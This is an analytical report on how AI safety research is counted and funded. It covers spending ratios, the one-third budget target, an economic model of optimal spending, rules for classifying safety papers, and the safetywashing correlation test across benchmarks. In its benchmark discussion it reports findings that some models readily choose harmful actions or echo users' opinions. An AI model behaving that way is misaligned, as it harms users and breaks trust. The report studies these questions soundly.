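The last row has one ratio because the staff estimates already include safety researchers at companies. The ratio ranges from 5,000 divided by 3,500 to 10,000 divided by 1,100. Some safety researchers are probably counted in both numbers, which would make the ratio too high.

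Even with generous estimates of capability spending, none of these versions of the ratio comes near 10,000 to 1. With company safety work included, AI spending would have to be at least $12 trillion a year, or about 40 percent of American GDP, to reach that ratio.

The ratios differ so much because they measure different things. The data centre ratio compares society's investment in physical equipment for AI with its spending on safety. It is a poor guide to research priorities because data centres are also used to serve customers and run safety experiments. If the whole industry resembled Anthropic in the first half of 2026, up to a third of the computing would serve customers. Excluding that third would lower the ratio from 167–407 to about 111–271.

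Data centre investment also buys equipment that lasts for years, while safety spending is mostly wages and other yearly costs. In one Anthropic deal, which Dina values at $63 billion, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic. An investment count would include the chips when the new company buys them, while Anthropic's accounts would show the cost of using them over several years, starting in 2027. Adding the two would count the same chips twice.

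The ratio based on research computing is better for judging how developers divide their efforts, because it excludes computing used to serve customers. It is still too high if safety researchers use some of the $70 billion, because their share is counted as capability spending. That share may also be missing from safety spending if the company estimate covers little more than pay.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $1.40 on research computing for every dollar of staff costs. If the estimate covers only pay and safety teams use computing in that proportion, company safety work would cost about $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion, and the lowest ratio for research computing would fall from 23:1 to about 16:1.

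The staff version of the ratio reflects what researchers choose, or are paid, to work on. It is much lower than the money versions, partly because capability research uses so much computing and partly because AI companies pay more than separate safety organisations. According to estimates on the wiki page, senior researchers earn $800,000 to $2 million a year at AI companies and $250,000 to $600,000 at the safety organisations. A safety researcher at a charity therefore counts the same as a company's capability researcher in a headcount but much less in a budget.

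Staff numbers are the relevant measure for a donor deciding whether safety needs more people, and a company's research budget is the relevant measure for a critic of its priorities. Few practical decisions depend on the data centre ratio, though it makes the most striking headline.

### The one-third target

In *Science* in 2024, Bengio and colleagues set a target for each organisation to spend at least one-third of its research budget on safety and ethical use, which means a ratio of other research to this work of at most 2 to 1. Grants from philanthropists don't help a company meet the target, because it applies to the company's own budget.

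Company safety work of $0.56 billion to $1.05 billion would be 0.8 to 1.5 percent of $70 billion in research computing. To reach a third, companies would have to spend about $23 billion a year on safety, or 22 to 42 times as much. If Anthropic spends 5 to 8 percent of its research budget on safety, it would have to multiply that share by four to seven.

The target rests on judgement rather than a cost-benefit calculation. It assumes that more research can solve many of the problems, and that safety work should grow with AI research. The second assumption is more debatable. A company that doubled its capability research would have to double its safety research too, even if the new work made its models no more dangerous. A company could also meet the target by cutting capability research, without spending more on safety.

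The ratio also depends heavily on how broadly a company defines "safety and ethical use". A company that counted content moderation, bias testing and customer privacy would be much closer to a third than one that counted only research on catastrophic risks.

Other dangerous industries seem to spend less than a third on safety. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that safety takes 15 to 25 percent of drug companies' research budgets, and says that nuclear safety spending never exceeded about 20 percent of spending on nuclear capabilities. A one-third share for safety in AI would equal 50 percent of capability spending. The page gives no sources for the drug or nuclear figures. The comparison is also imperfect because drug companies must test their products before selling them, while AI testing remains largely voluntary.

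### Jones's model in dollars

Unlike the one-third target, the result of Jones's economic model doesn't depend on how much companies spend on capability. He multiplied the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of life to get a rough estimate of 1.8 percent of GDP.

American GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so 1.8 percent is about $540 billion a year. The average of slightly over 8 percent from Jones's simulations would be about $2.4 trillion. Even the smaller sum exceeds the $500 billion assumed for data centres above, so spending that much on safety would bring the capability-to-safety ratio to about 1 to 1.

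The table keeps Jones's value of life and changes the two numbers that are hardest to know:

| Risk of extinction | Cut in the risk from 1% more spending | Best spending, share of GDP | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.8% | $540bn |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.18% | $54bn |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.18% | $54bn |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.018% | $5.4bn |

If both the risk and the effectiveness of spending in Jones's rough estimate are ten times too high, the estimate would still be $5.4 billion, about two to four times present spending. For $3 billion to be the right amount, the product of the three numbers would have to be 180 times smaller than in the rough estimate. That is possible, and spending nothing was the best choice in about a third of Jones's simulations. But concluding that $3 billion is enough requires considerable confidence that the risk is tiny or that the money would achieve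 almost nothing.

The effectiveness number, which Jones had to assume, is the weakest part of the argument, and it would probably fall as budgets grew. The wiki page estimates that the field could use 70 to 85 percent of the money productively at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but only 20 to 40 percent at $30 billion to $50 billion. These percentages look like guesses, but they imply that productive spending would rise from at most $1.7 billion to at least $6 billion, with a lot more waste. So Jones's model is a stronger argument for spending the next few billion dollars than for spending $540 billion.

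Hiring may be the first obstacle. The page estimates that 200 to 500 new safety researchers enter the field each year, and that the field would need 10,000 to 15,000 researchers to spend $5 billion to $10 billion a year well. Starting from 3,500 and adding 500 a year, it would take 13 years to reach 10,000. Companies could spend money on computing much sooner, but they would still need people who knew which experiments to run.

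## How the definition of safety changes the counts

Every count of papers, benchmarks or money depends on its inclusion rule, the test for deciding whether an item is safety work. Changing this rule can alter the share counted as safety work as much as several years of growth in safety research.

### Four inclusion rules

Most inclusion rules use one of four criteria:

- stated purpose: work counts if its authors or funders say they want it to make AI safer;
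- subject: work counts if its topic is on a list;
- what a test measures: a benchmark counts only if its scores reveal something that capability scores don't;
- effect on risk: work counts if it makes harm from AI less likely or less serious.

Grant records usually follow the funder's stated purpose, which is how tests of office work came to be classified as safety. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society radically), has a stricter rule. One of its compilers wrote that some papers by the researcher Hendrycks were borderline, one of which the compiler would now leave out. The work was good, but the compiler thought it would have been done even without concern about transformative AI.

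Researchers can also easily misstate the purpose of their work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warns that they may describe capability work as safety work to attract grants, and that people tend to accept whatever a famous safety researcher publishes as safety research.

A subject list is easier to apply to thousands of papers, but the lists differ widely. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* defines safety as preventing "unintended behavior". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also limits safety to unintended harm, so a test of whether criminals could use a model for hacking would count as security. At the other extreme, *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 900 papers on every stage of a model's life, including preparing training data and editing the model's knowledge.

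Most people care mainly about effect on risk, but it is the hardest criterion to apply. The AI Safety Research Tracker would ideally have scored papers by their relevance to extinction risk, but it found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes contradicted one another.

As a small step in this direction for benchmarks, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often users make it. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of self-harm requests, which make up 0.05 percent of real queries, so about 1 query in 91,000 would lead to a failure. For sexual content, the same formula gives about 1 in 110. Yu and colleagues print a much lower figure, but it doesn't match their inputs. The formula doesn't measure how much harm each failure does.

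### Six hard cases

The table applies the four rules to six kinds of work that counters often disagree about.

| Work | Stated purpose | Subject | What the test measures | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test (Cybench) | Safety, if the aim is to warn of misuse | Safety on most lists, security on some | Capability, if a higher score means more tasks solved | Depends on whether anyone acts on the result |
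| Hazardous-knowledge test (WMDP) | Safety | Safety on most lists, security on some | Depends on whether right answers raise or lower the score | Lower, if developers use it to remove dangerous knowledge |
| Factual accuracy test (SimpleQA) | Depends on the authors' aim | Responsible AI for Stanford HAI, but general accuracy work is not safety for ETO | Probably capability | Fewer harmful mistakes, but perhaps more help for criminals |
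| Training models to follow instructions | Often safety | Safety, under "alignment" | Mostly capability | Could go either way |
| Interpretability | Varies by paper | Safety | No standard test | Unknown |
| Fairness | Safety only if the field covers all harms | Safety for ETO, a separate class for the Tracker | Depends on the benchmark | Less discrimination, little effect on catastrophes |

None of the six gets the same clear answer from all four rules. For example, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 papers, lists one on training models to follow instructions among the influential contributions to safety, because a model that ignores its instructions is hard to control. But following instructions also makes a chatbot useful, and a model that does so will follow a criminal's instructions too unless it has learned to refuse.

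Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their statistical study because it had no well-established benchmarks. A rule based on test scores therefore can't classify interpretability, which is the largest subject in the Tracker.

### Recalculating safety's share of papers

The Tracker found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 conference papers from 2019 to 2026. It divides the safety papers into 17 subjects and publishes a total for each, so anyone who disagrees with its definition of safety can recalculate the count.

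| What counts as safety | Papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 subjects | 2,328 | 4.2% | 23 |
| All except interpretability (657) | 1,671 | 3.0% | 32 |
| All except interpretability and alignment training (457) | 1,214 | 2.2% | 45 |
| Red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations | 341 | 0.6% | 163 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 0.1% | 1,013 |

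Excluding alignment training and interpretability from the definition of safety cuts the share of papers counted as safety research almost in half, without changing the total number of papers. Excluding both is defensible, since alignment training makes models more useful and some interpretability research is ordinary engineering, but so is including both.

Using the last row to claim that other research outnumbers safety testing by 1,000 to 1 would be misleading, because the row compares one narrow subject with everything else at the conferences, including the other 2,273 safety papers. A fairer comparison would be between papers on dangerous-capability evaluations and papers that introduce capability benchmarks, but the Tracker doesn't count those separately.

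The totals cover all years, so they can't show exactly how the latest share would change. If the mix of subjects in 2026 was the same as in the whole period, removing interpretability and alignment training would lower safety's share that year from 8.3 to about 4.3 percent. But the mix did change over the period. Adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Removing interpretability would therefore probably reduce the growth in safety's share as well as the share itself.

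Removing a whole subject is a crude way to apply a stricter definition of safety, because it excludes the papers most relevant to safety along with the least relevant. The Tracker also rates, on a seven-point scale, how central safety is to each paper. A reader could count only papers above a chosen rating, though the ratings come from a language model and may reflect its makers' view of what safety is.

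### The safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace arguments about what safety means with a measurement. They asked whether models that are more capable in general also get better safety scores. If so, a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
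2. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This sum is the model's capability score.
4. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

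In symbols, the capability score of model *i* is

*w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂,

where each *z* is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56. This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results.

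Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two of their capability benchmarks was about 0.68.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people or AI graders prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
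| Hard science questions, used to study human supervision | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Bias, when the text contains the answer | BBQ, disambiguated | 0.77 |
| Bias, when the text doesn't contain the answer | BBQ, ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
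| Lacking hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

These results come from models released by mid-2024, such as Llama 3, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics or truth tend to rise with capability, but scores on tests of how it behaves often don't. Ren and colleagues offer this only as a possible pattern and advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability rather than guessing.

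They concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely track capability. Of 24 main results for chat models, 12 are above 0.40, but other reasonable choices would change that fraction:

- Leaving out GPQA and QuALITY, a reading test, gives 10 of 22, or 45 percent. Researchers have used both in safety experiments, but the AI Index lists GPQA as a capability benchmark.
- Giving a higher WMDP score for right answers gives 15 of 24, or 63 percent.
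- Counting strong negative correlations as well as positive ones gives 18 of 24, or 75 percent.

The second choice shows a limit of the method. Ren and colleagues scored a model as safer when it got more of WMDP's questions wrong. More capable models get more of them right, so the safety score has a strong negative correlation with capability. If right answers raised the score instead, the same data would give a correlation of 0.81 to 0.88, and WMDP would look like a capability benchmark.

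The same reasoning would apply to a hacking test such as Cybench, where the usual score rises as the model solves more tasks. The correlation is useful for predicting whether ordinary progress in AI will improve the score, but it isn't enough to decide whether a dangerous-capability evaluation is safety work.

### What later studies found

The idea of a general capability score has held up fairly well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

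Safety scores are much less unified. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained only 47 percent of the variation and fitted poorly. Three factors fitted best, one of which was how strictly a model refuses requests. A model could therefore be strong on one kind of safety and weak on another, and counting the benchmarks together hides this.

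In the largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight of the benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models similarly, even across subjects such as knowledge and reasoning, while safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked them differently. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

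Desai and colleagues also devised a test for whether an individual benchmark is mislabelled. They take its average correlation with benchmarks under a proposed new label, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtract its average correlation with the others under its current label. A positive result favours the new label.

For accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure bias, the result was 0.15 in favour of "reasoning", with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. In a typical question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify which of them is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. By contrast, OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals, fitted its existing label far better than any capability label.

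BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model. Some of the BBQ ticks in the AI Index may therefore partly reflect reasoning ability, even though they count as responsible AI reporting.

*PropensityBench* (2025) supports the distinction between knowledge and behaviour. It measured how readily models chose harmful actions and found that safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general quality as judged by users' votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and also among the most likely to choose harmful actions.

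A single correlation may be unreliable because it can depend on how a benchmark is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether they were unsafe. When they scored models on both safe and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71. When they scored only how often models recognised safe records as safe, it was 0.16. With a cut-off of 0.40, R-Judge would count as a capability benchmark under the first scoring method and a safety benchmark under the second.

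The correlations also depend on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 for the first nine models, but 0.16 for all 20. Even with Ren and colleagues' 26 models, a correlation could easily be off by 0.2. Discrim-Eval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals, had a correlation of 0.33 in their study, and a different set of models might have put it on the other side of the cut-off.

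Question format can also create a correlation. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Scores on a multiple-choice safety test may therefore correlate with scores on multiple-choice capability tests partly because some models are better at that format.

Time is another possible explanation, since newer models tend to be more capable and to have newer safety training. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) deals with this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, but this also removes some real progress.

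### Does a correlated test still measure safety?

A test can be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Newer cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, but a braking test still measures something that prevents deaths. Similarly, a medical chatbot that makes fewer factual mistakes will probably harm fewer patients, even if its maker improved it only by training a larger model.

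Ren and colleagues largely accept this point. They argue that researchers should spend their time on safety problems that will remain or get worse as models improve, because this can do more good than working on problems that will shrink. They also accept that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random scores would have a low correlation with everything.

A benchmark can also be poor for comparing models but good for comparing safety methods. The Brier score, for instance, measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but it also rewards being right. Across chat models its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, so it mostly shows which model is more accurate. But if a researcher applies two methods to the same model, a difference in the Brier score may show which method gives better confidence estimates. Comparing methods this way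 is ordinary safety research, though a developer could misuse a comparison between models for safetywashing.

Anyone counting safety benchmarks has to decide how to treat those that correlate with capability. Suppose a collection has 800 capability benchmarks and 200 safety benchmarks, half of which correlate highly with capability.

| Treatment of the 100 correlated benchmarks | Safety | Capability | Safety share | Capability benchmarks per safety benchmark |
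|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them as safety | 200 | 800 | 20% | 4 |
| Remove them from the collection | 100 | 800 | 11% | 8 |
| Move them to capability | 100 | 900 | 10% | 9 |

Moving these benchmarks out of the safety total more than doubles the apparent imbalance. This is only an illustration, because Ren and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks rather than a random sample, and it doesn't justify halving the count of 210 in Yu and colleagues' review. A benchmark's correlation also depends on the scoring method and the models, so there is no good reason to move it permanently. It is better to leave it in the safety total and publish its correlation beside it, so that readers can apply their own cut-off.

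### Catastrophic risks or all harms?

Researchers also disagree about which harms belong in the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for including all of them. It defines AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Yu and colleagues used almost the same definition for their catalogue.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly oppose the view that AI safety is about catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue that much of the field's core work doesn't depend on the size of the harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained such material, and the same research may help prevent both. Some catastrophic risks, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are larger versions of problems that researchers already study under other names.

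They also argue that the boundary of a field affects who gets funding and whom governments consult, so a narrow boundary gives lower priority to present harms before anyone has compared their importance. A narrow boundary also favours researchers who already accept the narrow view. Two teams could run similar experiments on current models, but only the team that linked its results to future catastrophes would count as doing safety research. Finally, a company could talk a lot about distant dangers while resisting rules on the harm its products do now.

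Work on catastrophes would no longer automatically get priority in the broader field that Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose. They say it would still get priority if it were the best way to reduce harm, but they suspect it isn't. Their definition also leaves out parts of AI ethics, such as research on who should hold power over AI and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion in their review of published research. They searched two databases in November 2023 for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, excluding papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. The largest group of the remaining papers was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images, which have little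 to do with extinction.

"AI Safety for Everyone" warns that equating safety with extinction risk could drive away researchers who don't share that concern, mislead the public about what the field does, and make sceptics resist useful safety measures. The paper does not argue for stopping work on extreme risks.

Their evidence shows that many people do safety research without thinking about extinction, but it can't establish how common this is. A search for "robust" is bound to find papers on noisy data. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the research on catastrophic risk appears. A different search could have found a far larger share of papers concerned with catastrophe.

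The strongest argument for a narrow definition is that protection against small harms may not work against large ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates "existential safety", which concerns threats to humanity's survival, from the safety of present systems. It says that solutions for present systems could help later. But a technique that works on today's AI and fails on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security, which might be worse than having no technique.

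A narrow count can also show whether research on a particular risk is growing, which a broad count can't. If research on fairness doubled while research on keeping control of advanced AI stayed the same, a broad count would show safety research growing, which would wrongly reassure someone concerned mainly about extinction. And for a funder who wants to know what would go undone without extra money, it makes sense to exclude research that companies or universities would do anyway.

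Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about shared techniques is persuasive, because nobody can reliably sort papers on jailbreak defences by how many people the jailbreaks might kill. Their practical argument is weaker, because it compares a narrow field with an ideal broad one in which people fund whatever reduces harm the most. Funders rarely know in advance which work will do that, and might favour problems that are easier to measure over more dangerous ones.

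Researchers can give separate totals for work on catastrophic risks, work on other harms, and work that applies to both, so they don't have to choose one definition of safety as a university department or conference does. Dividing company budgets this way would become harder if developers followed Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice not to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### Labelling errors

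People who agree on a definition of safety may still apply it differently, and a high rate of agreement can be partly due to chance. Suppose 30 percent of a set of articles are about safety. Two people who each labelled 30 percent of the articles as safety at random would agree 58 percent of the time, so agreement of 75 percent would be less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Automatic labels have problems too. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used the language model GPT-4o to sort papers into categories, and researchers then reviewed its choices and changed some. They acknowledged that some papers fit several categories, and a reader told them they had missed some of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses automatic scoring to find safety papers, includes irrelevant papers and misses relevant ones, according to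 its creator.

Two numbers describe these errors. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are about safety, and recall is the share of safety papers that the classifier flags. Precision depends heavily on how rare safety papers are, so a classifier that does very well in a test can do badly in use if safety papers are rarer there.

Suppose a collection has 100,000 papers, of which 3,000 are about safety. A classifier finds 80 percent of the safety papers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The table compares its performance on this collection and on a test set with a much larger proportion of safety papers.

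| | Safety papers flagged | Other papers flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set (900 safety, 2,100 other) | 720 | 42 | 762 | 94% |
| Full collection (3,000 safety, 97,000 other) | 2,400 | 1,940 | 4,340 | 55% |

The classifier performs equally well in both rows. But the full collection contains so many non-safety papers that mislabeling 2 percent of them produces almost as many false positives as correctly identified safety papers. The reported safety share is therefore 4.3 percent, above the real share of 3 percent, even though the classifier missed 600 safety papers.

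Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.0434 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.03, or 3 percent. The correction works only if the error rates come from papers like those in the collection.

The Tracker gives no error rates, but in 2019 it labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety. Even if all nine labels were wrong, its false-positive rate that year would have been 0.33 percent. At the same rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be false positives, so false positives probably don't explain most of the growth. The rate may have risen, though, because many more papers now discuss language models and use the vocabulary of safety research.

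A single accuracy score can hide such problems. Many researchers report F1, which combines precision and recall. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that called every record in R-Judge unsafe would have an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Its F1 would be that high because 53 percent of the records were unsafe.

### What a count should publish

For other people to check a count and redo it with their own definition, the compiler should publish:

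- the full list of items, including the rejected ones, with the search terms and date;
- the inclusion rule, with its decisions on hard cases such as interpretability and hacking tests;
- each item's subject and label, with the reason for the label;
- how often independent labellers agreed, and the precision and recall on a random sample of the collection;
- the total under at least one narrower and one broader rule;
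- for benchmarks, the correlation with capability, the models and scoring method behind it, and whether a higher score means safer.

The Tracker publishes its instructions to the language model, its labels and the reasons for them. Desai and colleagues released the models' answers and scores, so someone with a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the results.

Measuring recall is the most laborious item on the list. In the example above, the classifier missed 600 safety papers among the 95,660 it didn't flag, so reading 1,000 unflagged papers at random would turn up only about six on average. It is more efficient to read a larger proportion of the papers the classifier nearly flagged and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results to represent the whole collection.
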